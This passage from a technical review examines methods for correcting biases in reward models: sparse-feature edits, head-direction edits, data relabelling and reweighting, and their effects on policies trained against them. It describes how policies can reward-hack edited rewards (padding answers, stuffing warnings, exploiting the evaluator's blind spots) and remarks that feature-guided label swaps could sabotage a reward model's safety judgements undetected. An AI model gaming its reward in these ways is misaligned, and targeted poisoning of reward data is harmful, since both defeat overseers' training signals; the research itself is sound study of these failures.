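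The correction seems to have gone too far in two models. Skywork's accuracy became 20.8% on Easy and 81.5% on Hard, almost the reverse of its original bias, and URM's scores were similar. A fairer comparison would use a method that removes only each state's own component along the formatting direction, at a single layer, with the strength tuned on separate data. Liu, Miao and colleagues found that editing the reward head along better-chosen directions avoids this kind of collapse. Sun and colleagues have shown that their ten features work better than one crude alternative, which is a much weaker claim than that the features are necessary.

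Two other controls would help show that the chosen features cause the improvement, but neither appears in the main text or the appendices. One would measure accuracy on RM-Bench after replacing the hidden states with their reconstructions, without zeroing any features. The other would zero ten random features that activate about as often as the chosen ones. Both matter because ablation, unlike a weight edit, can change scores even where the features are inactive. Sun and colleagues measured how far reconstruction moves individual scores, but not whether it changes rankings.

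Another of their experiments partly fills the gap. They repeated the feature search on the Skywork model with different numbers of answer pairs. Each time, they zeroed the ten features the search selected and counted how many were among the original ten.

| Pairs used | Features shared with the original ten | Easy | Normal | Hard | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3 | −8.1 | −4.6 | +0.8 | −3.9 |
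| 100 | 6 | −0.9 | +0.2 | +1.4 | +0.3 |
| 500 | 10 | −5.0 | −0.8 | +9.2 | +1.2 |
| 1,000 | 9 | −4.7 | −0.9 | +6.8 | +0.5 |

The choice of features matters, because the four lists produced different gains on Hard. If reconstruction alone caused the gain, the lists should have produced similar gains, at least if they cover similar layers. The list from 50 pairs was a bad choice, since it lowered Normal accuracy by 4.6 points and barely helped on Hard.

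The gain on Hard was 1.4 points with 100 pairs and 9.2 with 500. Sun and colleagues describe the results with at least 100 pairs as comparable to the default, which is roughly true of overall accuracy but not of Hard. The lists from 100 and 500 pairs differ in four features, which seem to account for most of the gap on Hard.

Another experiment on the Skywork model varied the number of zeroed features from 5 to 50. Zeroing more features brought accuracy on the three splits closer together, while Normal accuracy stayed between 74.0% and 74.9%. Overall accuracy peaked at about 72.1% with 30 features. Formatting is apparently spread over more than ten features in this model, so zeroing ten is a cautious setting that doesn't fully remove the bias.

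In a final check, they searched for features using 500 pairs of Markdown and plain answers from RM-Bench. Seven of the ten features were the same, and the gain on Hard rose to 13.2 points. This figure is probably somewhat optimistic because RM-Bench was used for both the search and the test.

### Using features to find bad training data

A slower approach is to edit the training data instead of the reward model's internals. Researchers use features to find the preference pairs that train the model to reward the wrong things, remove or relabel those pairs, and retrain the model.

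*SAFER* applies this to safety. The researchers trained reward models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters on about 102,000 preference pairs, then trained an autoencoder with 16,384 features on each model's hidden states at the ends of sentences. They scored every feature by

$$s_i = \frac{h_i^{+} - h_i^{-}}{h_i^{+} + h_i^{-} + C},$$

where $h_i^{+}$ is the feature's total activation over the chosen answers and $h_i^{-}$ its total over the rejected ones. The constant $C$ is the average of $h^{+} + h^{-}$ across all features, and it stops rare features from scoring highly by chance. If $C$ is 100, a feature with totals of 300 and 100 scores 0.40, while one with totals of 3 and 1 scores only 0.02. Without $C$ both would score 0.50. Zhang and colleagues used this method to pick the safety feature they edited in SARM.

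GPT-4o then rated the features with the largest positive or negative scores for relevance to safety, and the researchers kept 32 with the top rating. They called a feature safe if it was more active on chosen answers and unsafe if it was more active on rejected ones. For each answer, they added up the activations of the safe features, subtracted those of the unsafe features, and divided by the answer's length in tokens. A pair's score was the chosen answer's result minus the rejected answer's. A low score suggests that an annotator preferred the less safe answer, or that a reward model would learn little about safety from the pair.

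They removed the lowest-scoring 4% of pairs and retrained. Accuracy on the safety part of RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2, rose from 92.3% to 94.2% for the smaller model and from 94.9% to 96.5% for the larger one. Accuracy on chat also rose slightly. Removing random pairs left the smaller model between 91.2% and 93.0%, depending on how many they removed, so the gain is not much larger than the variation between training runs. But both models did better than their starting point at all five removal rates from 2% to 10%. When GPT-4o-mini scored the pairs directly, without any features, the smaller model reached at most 92.8%.

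A test in the opposite direction gives stronger evidence that the features pick out relevant data. The researchers swapped the chosen and rejected answers in the highest-scoring 0.5% of pairs (about 500). The smaller model's safety accuracy fell from 92.3% to 83.1%, while chat accuracy stayed at 89%. With 5% of pairs swapped, safety fell to 71.8% and chat was 91.3%. When the same number of pairs was chosen by reward margin instead, safety fell to 77.7% and chat to 57.5%. Using the features to select pairs therefore made the damage more specific, and the same method could help someone sabotage a reward model without lowering its general scores.

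Sorting features by whether they are more active on chosen or rejected answers can misclassify them, though. Feature 11702 activates on language about respect and avoiding harm, but *SAFER* counts it as unsafe because it is more active on rejected answers. In one example, the rejected answer is a refusal to explain a "backstab" move in the video game *Dark Souls*. The feature probably picks up needless caution in this case. But when it activates on a cautious answer to a dangerous request, it lowers that answer's safety score.

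*SAFER* also tests a direct edit on a small scale. The researchers multiplied the activation of one safety feature by five while the reward model scored 20 safety pairs and 20 chat pairs. The chosen answers' scores rose by an average of 1.04 in the safety pairs and 0.02 in the chat pairs. As with SARM, the averages cover only chosen answers, so they don't show whether the margin over rejected answers changed. The researchers give both scores for one pair, in which the chosen answer rose from 4.72 to 5.94 and the rejected one stayed the same, so the margin grew by 1.22.

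### Features from the text instead of the reward model

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, look for features in the preference data rather than inside a reward model. They convert the two answers in each pair into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, and train a small autoencoder on the difference between the two embeddings. About four of its 32 features are active for any pair. Each feature represents a way two answers can differ, and its sign shows which answer has more of that quality. A language model describes each feature, and the researchers discard descriptions that fail to predict the feature's values on new pairs. They then use regression to estimate how much each feature affects an answer's chance of being preferred, with length held constant.

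They applied this to seven preference datasets. In data from LMArena, a website where people compare chatbots, the strongest preference was against refusals, which lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points. In the pairs where the refusal feature was largest, one answer typically refused a toxic request, and people tended to choose the other, which often complied.

Movva and colleagues swapped the preferred answer in up to 1,000 of these pairs and trained a 3-billion-parameter reward model on the result. Its accuracy on the safety part of RewardBench 2 rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, where guessing would give 25%. Its accuracy in the other domains changed by no more than the margin of error. The effect on safety is far larger than *SAFER* achieved by removing pairs, but the starting accuracy was unusually low, and 46.2% is about half the 91.3% that SARM scores without an edit.

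Movva and colleagues' method can also be used for a simple form of weight edit. Their regression gives each feature a coefficient. For the feature that distinguishes paragraphs from bulleted lists, they fitted a separate coefficient for each annotator and left the other features' coefficients fixed. Most annotators preferred lists, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs. Fitting the coefficient on 16 conversations per person improved predictions of that person's other choices by up to 1.1%. The gain is small, but the procedure adapts to people's taste in formatting without adapting to their politics.

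On average, these 32 features captured only 67% of a fine-tuned reward model's improvement over guessing. Movva and colleagues excluded maths and coding questions, because text embeddings are unlikely to show whether an answer is correct.

### What retraining can change, and what it costs

A weight edit multiplies a feature's contribution to the reward by the same factor for every response. If an editor raises the weight of a "refusal" feature, every refusal that activates it is rewarded more, including a refusal to answer a harmless question. Relabelling can be more selective. If the relabelled pairs all involve dangerous requests, and a direct answer is still the preferred response to harmless requests in other pairs, the model can learn to treat the two kinds of refusal differently. Retraining can also teach a model a distinction it has no feature for yet, because it changes the layers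 that produce the hidden states.

Movva and colleagues give an example in which changing a single weight would be a poor fix. In one dataset, mentioning environmental sustainability lowered an answer's chance of winning by 34 percentage points. Most annotators placed themselves in the political centre or on the left, and the researchers think answers mentioning sustainability lost because the topic wasn't relevant to the prompts. A reward model trained on this data might penalise the topic even when someone asks about it. Setting the feature's weight to zero would remove that penalty, but the model would also stop penalising irrelevant mentions. Adding training pairs in which sustainability is relevant could teach the model to tell the two cases apart.

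Changing the training data can also affect style more than zeroing ten features did. Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, estimated how giving more weight to each training pair would affect a reward model's loss on RM-Bench's Easy, Normal and Hard splits. They then calculated weights that should make the model worse on Easy and better on Hard, and retrained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model with them. Hard accuracy rose from 42.4% to 56.6%, Easy fell from 87.6% to 73.6%, and Normal fell from 70.6% to 69.1%. The gap between Easy and Hard shrank by 62%, compared with about 30% for SteerRM, although the reward models were different.

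The target for this reweighting came from RM-Bench, so RewardBench 2 is the more independent test. Accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell by 1.4 points. A more detailed target, which treated each of five subject categories separately, raised overall RM-Bench accuracy by 1.7 points but lowered RewardBench 2 accuracy by 4.3 points.

As a side effect, the first reweighting made accuracy collapse on safety prompts that the model should answer rather than refuse. Because each weight belongs to a particular training pair, Wang, Donoway and Murfet could trace most of the collapse to a small class of pairs and confirm the cause with another experiment. Data weights, like features, can sometimes be reused. The weights carried over without recalculation to Gemma models with 2 billion and 27 billion parameters, and partly to a Llama model.

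Retraining requires access to the preference data and a new training run for every change. *SAFER* used about 150 GPU-hours to train its reward models, which are small by current standards, plus 15 for the autoencoders and feature extraction. SteerRM finds its features in a few minutes on four GPUs, but it adds 10–15% overhead to scoring every answer. If a reward model will score millions of answers during policy training, this overhead could eventually make retraining the more efficient choice.

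The results of retraining are also harder to predict. A new run can change any ranking, and results vary somewhat even when the data stay the same. When Wang, Donoway and Murfet trained the unmodified model five times, Hard accuracy had a standard deviation of 1.2 points. Telling a small improvement from chance therefore takes several runs, whereas an edit to a fixed model gives the same scores each time and is easy to undo.

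Retraining also does not always correct a bias more effectively than editing. Liu, Miao and colleagues fine-tuned five reward models with two methods for reducing bias, which raised hard accuracy by an average of 4.2 and 2.0 points. Editing only the reward head raised it by 8.3 points.

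## Sparse-feature directions compared with other edits of the reward head

The head edits that beat fine-tuning come from BiasReducer, which Liu, Miao and colleagues posted in September 2026. Their experiments include the most direct test of whether a sparse feature shows where to edit an ordinary reward model. They trained features to track named attributes, then edited the head either along the feature's decoder vector or along the direction in which the hidden state varies with the feature. Editing along the decoder vector achieved almost nothing.

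### Training features to match attributes

Liu, Miao and colleagues chose seven attributes in advance: length, verbosity, formatting, emoji and exclamation marks, confidence, hedging and sycophancy. For each reward model they took about 54,000 preference pairs and subtracted the rejected answer's hidden state from the preferred answer's. They then trained an autoencoder to reconstruct these differences, with one coordinate reserved for each attribute.

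Training ties a coordinate to its attribute partly through measurements of the text. For example, the length coordinate has to track the difference in word count. Most coordinates are also trained on rewritten answers, so the length coordinate has to rise when an answer is lengthened and fall when it is shortened. One extra coordinate captures whatever all the rewrites have in common, which keeps traces of the rewriting process out of the named coordinates.

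The result is only loosely a sparse autoencoder. It has 128 to 256 coordinates, depending on the reward model, and half of them are active at once. In SARM, at most 192 of 65,536 features are active at once.

For each attribute, the researchers tried twelve edit strengths from 0.125 to 2 and kept the one that changed reward scores most without lowering accuracy on 13,172 held-out pairs by more than two percentage points. They tested the edits on RM-Bench's Hard split, Arena-StyleConflict and JudgeBiasBench. They built Arena-StyleConflict from 1,000 pairs in which people preferred one answer to another that was at least 1.3 times as long and had at least as much formatting. JudgeBiasBench has seven subsets, each about one superficial quality such as assertiveness or appeals to authority.

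The table shows average gains in pairwise accuracy over five reward models, in percentage points. RRM is the better of the two fine-tuning methods.

| Method | RM-Bench Hard | Arena-StyleConflict | JudgeBiasBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| One edit, decoder vector | +0.5 | +0.4 | +0.6 |
| One edit, covariance direction | +6.2 | +15.7 | +6.0 |
| Same, features trained without attribute supervision | +4.4 | +6.9 | +1.1 |
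| Up to four edits, covariance direction | +8.3 | +18.0 | +6.9 |
| Fine-tuning (RRM) | +4.2 | +4.8 | +4.6 |

Most of the small gain from decoder vectors came from one model, Qwen3-1.7B, which improved by 1.7 to 2.3 points. None of the other four gained more than 0.8 points on any benchmark. Liu, Miao and colleagues don't specify whether they chose new strengths for the decoder edits, and if they reused the old ones, the comparison is somewhat unfair. But new strengths might not have helped much. A decoder edit changes the head in proportion to $w^{\top}d$, so if the decoder vector is nearly at right angles to the head, even doubling the strength does very little.

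### Why the two directions differ

Covariance measures how far two quantities rise and fall together. Let $C$ be the covariance between the hidden state $h$ and the feature's activation $z$, with one entry for each coordinate of $h$. The reward is $w^{\top}h$ plus a constant, so its covariance with the feature is

$$\text{Cov}(w^{\top}h,\, z) = w^{\top}C .$$

An edit of strength $\lambda$ along $C$ gives a new head $w'$. If we ignore the small constant that prevents division by zero,

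$$w'^{\top}C = w^{\top}C - \lambda\,\frac{w^{\top}C}{C^{\top}C}\,C^{\top}C = (1-\lambda)\,w^{\top}C .$$

At $\lambda = 1$ this is zero. On the source data, the reward no longer tends to rise or fall with the feature. A full edit along a decoder vector $d$ of length one leaves

$$w^{\top}C - (w^{\top}d)(d^{\top}C),$$

which is generally not zero.

What remains comes largely from other features. If the hidden state is roughly a sum of decoder vectors multiplied by activations, then for feature $a$

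$$C_a \approx \text{Var}(z_a)\,d_a + \sum_{j \neq a} \text{Cov}(z_j, z_a)\,d_j .$$

The covariance direction is the feature's own decoder vector plus a share of the decoder vector of every feature that tends to vary with it. Reconstruction error adds another term, which could be large here because the researchers trained the autoencoder on differences between answers but applied it to single answers. The covariance and decoder directions would be the same if length were unrelated to everything else, but long answers also tend to have more headings, examples and caveats. A decoder edit leaves the rewards for those in place, whereas a covariance edit changes them along with the reward for length.

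Suppose a hidden state has two coordinates, where the first reflects word count and the second reflects how much the answer explains. The head is $w = (1, 1)$, the decoder vector of a length feature is $d = (1, 0)$, and the covariance direction is $C = (1, 2)$. The reward's covariance with the feature is $1 + 2 = 3$. The decoder edit sets the first weight to zero, which gives $(0, 1)$. The covariance edit subtracts $3/5$ of $C$, which gives $(1 - 0.6,\; 1 - 1.2) = (0.4,\; -0.2)$.

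| Head | Weights | Covariance with length feature | Reward for one unit more length | Reward for one unit more explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (1, 1) | 3 | +1 | +1 |
| Decoder edit | (0, 1) | 2 | 0 | +1 |
| Covariance edit | (0.4, −0.2) | 0 | +0.4 | −0.2 |

After the decoder edit, longer answers still tend to score higher because they tend to explain more. After the covariance edit they don't, but the head now penalises explanation, so between two answers of the same length it now prefers the one that explains less. It also still rewards length when the amount of explanation is fixed. These two effects cancel only when extra length comes with the typical amount of extra explanation, which is two units for each unit of length.

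This is an improvement if the extra explanation in the second coordinate is padding, because the covariance edit then removes a bias that the decoder edit misses. If readers want the explanation, the edit removes a signal the reward model should keep. The covariance is the same in both cases, so the editor can't use it to distinguish them. A weaker edit with $\lambda = 0.5$ is a compromise that changes the head to $(0.7, 0.4)$, which halves the covariance and still rewards explanation.

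The cancellation also depends on the data. If long answers in a new dataset contain more repetition and less explanation, the edited reward may again vary with length.

When Liu, Miao and colleagues computed the covariance from differences between paired answers, the average gain from a single edit fell to 2.3 points on RM-Bench Hard and turned slightly negative on the other two benchmarks. It is unclear why, since preferences depend only on margins and one might therefore expect this covariance to work better.

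### Removing a bias or reversing it

At strengths above 1, the factor $(1-\lambda)$ is negative, so the edit reverses the sign of the reward's covariance with the feature. In the two-coordinate example, $\lambda = 1.5$ gives the head $(0.1, -0.8)$ and a covariance of −1.5, so answers that are longer in the typical way lose points.

The benchmarks make it hard to tell whether an edit removed a bias or reversed it. People preferred the shorter answer in every Arena-StyleConflict pair, so a reward model that always chose the shorter answer would score 100%. With up to four edits, the accuracy of RM-Mistral-7B rose from 20.3% to 56.1%. The edits may have reduced the effect of length on the reward, or they may have made longer answers score lower. For Qwen3-1.7B, the length edit on this benchmark had a strength of 1.5, which on its own would reverse the relationship between length and reward at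 half its original size.

The same ambiguity affects RM-Bench, because Liu, Miao and colleagues report only the Hard split. The limit on lost accuracy in ordinary preference pairs gives some protection. Full-strength edits raised the Hard accuracy of one model, GRM-8B, by 22.8 points, compared with 9.2 at the strengths the researchers chose. They presumably rejected the stronger edits because accuracy on the held-out pairs fell by more than the two-point limit. If so, much of the available gain on style in that model came with less accurate judgements elsewhere.

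### How much the attribute labels matter

Supervision did make the features more accurate. In an autoencoder trained on the same pairs without supervision, the correlation between each measured attribute and its best-matching coordinate averaged 0.26. Supervision raised the average to 0.55, but a coordinate with that correlation still accounts for only about 30% of the variation in its attribute.

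The direction of the edit mattered more than the quality of the feature. Editing unsupervised features along the covariance direction raised the RM-Bench Hard score by 4.4 points, while editing supervised features along their decoder vectors raised it by 0.5. In the reward model GRM-3B, single edits worked better with unsupervised features than with supervised ones on two of the three benchmarks.

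Liu, Miao and colleagues also measured leakage, the extent to which a coordinate meant for one attribute responds to another. When they trained without the text measurements, leakage rose from about 0.08 to 0.31 and the correlation with the intended attribute fell to 0.17. The multi-edit version still gained 7.1 points on RM-Bench Hard and 13.7 on Arena-StyleConflict, compared with 8.3 and 18.0 originally. The gain fell proportionally more on JudgeBiasBench, from 6.9 to 2.8, probably because its subsets target particular biases, so confusing attributes does more harm there.

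A good result on a style benchmark is weak evidence that an edit changes the attribute it is named after. For Qwen3-1.7B, the selection method ranked sycophancy as the most important attribute on RM-Bench Hard, and the sycophancy edit raised accuracy by 4.4 points. The answers in that benchmark differ in length and formatting, not in how much they agree with the user, so the edit must also have changed how the model rewards style. This would be expected if the covariance direction includes features that merely occur alongside sycophancy.

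The best edit also varied between datasets and models. On Arena-StyleConflict, the length edit raised the same model's accuracy by 16.4 points, while the sycophancy edit raised it by 6.1. The sycophancy edit slightly lowered RM-Mistral-7B's accuracy on all three benchmarks.

Liu, Miao and colleagues therefore choose edits separately for each dataset, without using its preference labels. They rank attributes by how strongly the original reward varies with each one and by how much each edit would change the scores, then add the two ranks. On JudgeBiasBench, the edits they selected included the most effective edit in 30 of 35 cases. Picking four of the seven at random would include it in 20 cases on average.

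Always using the edit that had worked best on the source data gave average gains of 6.6 points on RM-Bench Hard and 10.1 and 1.0 points on the other two benchmarks. Choosing one edit per dataset gave 6.2, 15.7 and 6.0 points, which was better on those two benchmarks but not on RM-Bench Hard. An editor therefore can't expect one "length" or "sycophancy" correction to work equally well on every dataset.

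### Removing several directions at once

An editor can also find directions without an autoencoder. In June 2026, Liu, Bo and colleagues posted HARVE and RewardHackBench, a benchmark of 1,203 answer pairs. Each pair has a sound answer and a "hacked" one that looks as good but is worse. In the 784 pairs on law, policy and compliance, GPT-5-mini rewrote a sound answer to add one flaw while keeping its length and structure. The flaw might be citing invented cases, leaving out part of a legal test, or dropping needed qualifiers such as "likely".

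For each of eight reward models, they chose the three or four kinds of flaw that the model handled worst. For each kind, they took the training pairs in which the model scored the hacked answer higher and averaged the differences between the two answers' hidden states to get a direction. Each kind had only about 20 training pairs, and some directions were averaged from just three. They then subtracted from the head $\alpha$ times its projection onto the space spanned by these directions.

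For any direction $v$ in that space, the edited head satisfies

$$w'^{\top}v = (1-\alpha)\,w^{\top}v .$$

As with $\lambda$, a strength of 1 removes the dependence and a higher strength reverses it. Liu, Bo and colleagues describe values above 1 as a stronger correction, and they chose such values for all eight models. For RM-Mistral-7B they chose 2.5, which makes the model penalise these directions 1.5 times as strongly as it had rewarded them.

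The way they estimate the directions helps explain this choice. Each direction is the average hidden-state difference over pairs that the model got wrong, so $w^{\top}v$ is proportional to the hacked answers' average score lead over the sound answers in those pairs. Setting $\alpha = 1$ reduces that average lead to zero, and only a strength above 1 gives the sound answers the higher average score.

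| Reward model | Strength | Target flaws | Other flaws | RM-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3 0.6B | 1.25 | +32.3 | +4.4 | +5.1 |
| InternLM2 1.8B | 1.10 | +20.0 | +1.2 | −0.1 |
| GRM-Llama-3.2 3B | 1.25 | +36.4 | −0.4 | +3.6 |
| Skywork-V2-Llama-3.2 3B | 1.25 | +17.3 | +1.0 | +1.5 |
| RM-Mistral 7B | 2.50 | +22.4 | +4.2 | +20.7 |
| FsfairX 8B | 1.75 | +29.5 | +0.9 | +3.9 |
| Skywork-Llama-3.1 8B | 1.10 | +18.5 | −1.6 | +6.5 |
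| InternLM2 20B | 1.60 | +15.2 | −1.9 | +1.1 |

Liu, Bo and colleagues report an average gain of 21.1 points on the target flaws, but their per-model results average 24.0. They also state that all eight models improved on the other flaws, but their figures show small losses in three. The target gains are impressive either way, especially as the test pairs were separate from the pairs used to find the directions. The RM-Bench results are less independent because the researchers considered RM-Bench accuracy when choosing the strengths.

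Losses in individual domains can be larger than the averages show. In GRM-3B, Hard accuracy rose from 31.8% to 64.3% on chat and from 26.2% to 47.1% on code, but fell from 36.2% to 28.9% on maths. The 0.6-billion-parameter Skywork model lost seven points on code. One of the directions removed from GRM-3B came from legal answers whose hedges had been deleted. Reversing it might penalise confident language in general, which could lower accuracy in maths, where a correct answer often needs no hedge. This explanation is speculative, and testing it would require removing that direction alone.

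### One direction or several

Liu, Bo and colleagues argue that reward hacking involves several interacting directions rather than a single bias, such as one toward polished writing. To test this, they estimated a style direction by comparing the longest quarter of sound answers with the shortest quarter. They split each hacking direction into a part along the style direction and a part perpendicular to it. The hacking and style directions overlapped noticeably, with an average cosine of 0.40.

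Removing the whole hacking direction raised accuracy on target flaws by 16.7 points on average. Removing only the style direction lowered it by 0.8 points, and removing only the rest of the hacking direction raised it by 5.3. Because the 16.7-point gain far exceeds the 4.5 points that the separate effects add up to, the paper concludes that the two parts interact.

A linear head can produce this pattern without any interaction, because accuracy changes only when a margin crosses zero. Suppose a hacked answer leads a sound one by 0.8. Style and the specific flaw each add 0.5 to its lead, and everything else favors the sound answer by 0.2. Removing either contribution leaves the hacked answer ahead by 0.3, and removing both puts the sound answer ahead by 0.2. The effects on the margin add up exactly, but only the combined edit changes the ranking. Removing a whole hacking direction isn't quite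 the same as removing its two parts separately, but the same threshold applies.

The experiment shows that a general style correction won't fix these flaws. It doesn't show how many directions an editor needs, because it splits each direction into parts and doesn't compare removing one hacking direction with removing three or four.

### Which biases respond to a linear edit

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, looked for biases that a single direction can't correct. They tested five reward models and computed each direction by taking the average hidden state of answers with a property and subtracting the average for answers without it. They remove the component along that direction from the hidden state just before the head. If the head is linear, this is the same as a head-direction edit:

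$$w^{\top}(h - \alpha\,p\,p^{\top}h) = (w - \alpha\,p\,p^{\top}w)^{\top}h,$$

where $p$ is the direction, scaled to length one.

The edit worked well on length bias. Fein and colleagues used school maths problems and paired a wrong answer with a correct one that was either concise or verbose. A reward model from the Allen Institute for AI preferred the correct answer 81% of the time when it was concise but 56% when it was verbose. The edit raised the verbose figure to 76% and left the concise one almost unchanged. DeBERTa, an older model, had the opposite bias and chose the correct answer 84% of the time when it was verbose but 50% when it was concise. After the edit, both figures were about 46%, so its high score on verbose answers had come from favouring length.

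A direction learned from maths problems had less clear effects elsewhere. On RewardBench 2, the edit cut the correlation between score and answer length from 0.61 to 0.07 for DeBERTa but raised it from 0.37 to 0.44 for the Allen Institute model. Fein and colleagues interpret such increases as correcting models that penalise length too much. But the Allen Institute model already tended to give longer answers higher scores on this benchmark, so the increase isn't obviously an improvement.

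They also tested the length edit in best-of-N selection on general prompts, using a direction computed from similar prompts instead of the maths problems. The average size of the correlation between reward and length among answers to the same prompt fell from 0.10 to 0.04. On maths problems, the accuracy of the selected answers rose from 62.1% to 62.8%.

The models also penalised expressions of doubt. When a correct answer began with "I'm not entirely sure", they preferred it to a wrong answer 22.6 percentage points less often on average. After the edit, this penalty was between −3.6 and 1.8 points in each model. But the edit also weakened the preference for direct correct answers over hedged ones. On the maths questions that Skywork-Llama-8B could answer, the share of cases where it scored the direct correct answer above the hedged version fell from 100% to 60%. The researchers consider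 the direct answer better, so the edit removed some of the signal they wanted to keep.

The uncertainty edit left average accuracy on RewardBench 2 at 70.1%, but Fein and colleagues found 257 cases across the five models in which it changed whether the chosen answer outscored the best rejected one. GPT-5.1 rated the newly preferred answers as expressing more uncertainty, at an average of 3.3 out of 10 compared with 2.4. The edit therefore appears to do what its name suggests, but it corrected some rankings and made others wrong, which the average accuracy doesn't show.

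Position bias is a preference for answers listed in a particular place. The edit made DeBERTa's accuracy on multiple-choice questions depend much less on the answer's position, but it hardly changed this dependence in Skywork-Llama-8B.

Strength mattered most in a test of stated confidence. Fein and colleagues added "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to answers and measured the correlation between the level that each model preferred and whether the answer was correct. They then removed three directions, one for each level:

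| Reward model | No edit | Strength 0.5 | Strength 1.0 | Strength 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.01 |
| Allen Institute Llama-8B | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.13 | −0.01 |

In the two Llama models, full removal destroyed much of the useful relationship between confidence and correctness, while half-strength edits preserved or improved it. At strength 1.5, the relationship nearly vanished in all three models, including the one that had gained most from full removal.

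Fein and colleagues selected questions that a reward model could answer correctly, then added a user's suggestion to the prompt. When the suggestion was wrong, the models preferred responses that agreed with it in 24% to 63% of cases. Editing along the agreement direction couldn't reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without also reducing agreement with correct ones or causing other problems.

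A linear head gives agreement a single weight, whether the user is right or wrong. To penalise only mistaken agreement, the head would need a separate direction for mistaken agreement in the hidden state. BiasReducer's sycophancy edit may therefore penalise all agreement, and a benchmark in which the agreeable answer is always the worse one can't detect this.

Fein and colleagues also found that reward scores vary with how typical an answer is of a particular language model's writing. The average correlations were about 0.1, though some reached 0.2 to 0.4 for individual language models. They argue that a single linear edit can't remove this bias because style is mixed up with content, but they support this with correlations, not with an edit that failed to remove the bias.

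### What carries over to editing feature weights

All these edits act on dense heads that take the whole final hidden state as input. None of the three groups changed a feature's weight in SARM. BiasReducer's poor results with decoder edits don't show that weight edits would be weak, because SARM's scores don't involve decoder vectors. BiasReducer's small autoencoder also differs so much from SARM's that its decoder vectors may not be representative.

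The problem of correlated features does carry over. If an editor sets the weight of SARM's feature $i$ to zero, the reward's covariance with that feature becomes

$$\sum_{j \neq i} w_j\,\text{Cov}(z_j, z_i) .$$

If the feature tracks length, and features for headings and examples keep their positive weights, longer answers will still tend to score higher, as they did after the decoder edit in the two-coordinate example.

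The editor could apply the covariance method to SARM's weights instead, subtracting a multiple of the vector whose entries are $\text{Cov}(z_j, z_i)$. That would bring the sum to zero on the source data, but it would change the weight of every feature that varies with length. Scores would then change even for answers on which the length feature is inactive, and the weights of some useful features might change sign.

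## Policies selected or trained with an edited reward

A covariance edit removes the correlation between reward and length only on answers like those in the source data, and a policy's answers can become different from those during training. In the earlier example with one coordinate for length and one for explanation, this edit left the head at $(0.4, -0.2)$. A policy that learns to write longer answers without explaining more gains 0.4 reward per unit of length, plus 0.2 for each unit of explanation it drops. The decoder edit gave the head $(0, 1)$, which gives no reward for padding. Decoder edits did almost nothing on BiasReducer's benchmarks, but in this example the decoder edit would be safer to train on.

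### How optimisation can defeat a good edit

Raising a feature's weight carries a different risk. The following invented example adapts one from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026). An editor triples the weight of a "safety warnings" feature from 0.10 to 0.30, and the policy writes three kinds of answer:

| Kind of answer | Share of answers | Score from other features | Activation | Score before edit | Score after edit |
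|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 49% | 1.0 | 2 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| Careless | 49% | 0.7 | 1 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Almost nothing but warnings | 2% | 0.1 | 8 | 0.9 | 2.5 |

The edit widens the margin between careful and careless answers from 0.4 to 0.6, as intended. If answers made up of warnings are the worst of the three kinds, accuracy on random pairs of answers of different kinds falls only from 96% to 92%. But best-of-N selection now picks an answer made up of warnings whenever the pool contains one, and the chance of that is 28% with 16 answers, 73% with 64 and 99% with 256. Before the edit, it would almost never have picked one.

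Reinforcement learning has a similar effect. Developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the original policy $\pi_0$. With a penalty of strength $\lambda$, the ideal trained policy is

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\lambda}.$$

With $\lambda = 1$, the share of answers made up of warnings rises from 2% to 6%. With a weaker penalty of $\lambda = 0.2$, it rises to 78%, whereas training on the unedited reward would reduce it below 1%.

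SARM might be especially easy to exploit in this way because it scores only the final token. If an editor raised the weight of "Ethical considerations", a policy might learn to end every answer with the kind of polite offer that activates this feature.

Lowering a feature's weight can fail if the editor leaves related features unchanged. Suppose a "length" feature now has a weight of zero, but the model still rewards headings. If both answers in most test pairs have about the same number of headings, the reward for headings hardly affects the test results. But a policy can still raise its reward by adding headings to every answer.

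Setting a feature's weight to zero also removes any protection the feature gave. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes optimisation as pushing a policy into the "null space" of its evaluator, meaning changes the evaluator doesn't detect. For a linear head, these are changes to the hidden state at right angles to $w$. If an edit removes the reward's dependence on hedging, for example, the policy can drop useful caveats without losing reward.

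### Over-optimisation

Over-optimisation occurs when further training raises the reward model's score while the answers get worse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), using a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They trained proxy reward models on the gold model's preferences and optimised policies against the proxies. They used the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence to measure how far each policy had moved from its starting point. It is zero when two policies assign the same probabilities and grows as they differ.

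For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed the curve

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\text{KL}},$$

which rises, peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, and then falls. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model's size and training data. Larger policies over-optimised about as much as smaller ones, and a KL penalty did not measurably improve the gold score at a given divergence.

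An edited reward model would have its own curve, so testing it at only one value of $d$ could mislead. Suppose an edit raises $\alpha$ from 1.0 to 1.1 and $\beta$ from 0.5 to 0.6. The edited model then produces a better policy than the original at $d = 1$, with a gold score of 1.1 compared with 1.0, but a worse one at $d = 5$, with 0.67 compared with 0.98.

Correcting one known bias may not reduce over-optimisation. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues studied methods that train a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. They found that correcting for length did not reduce over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

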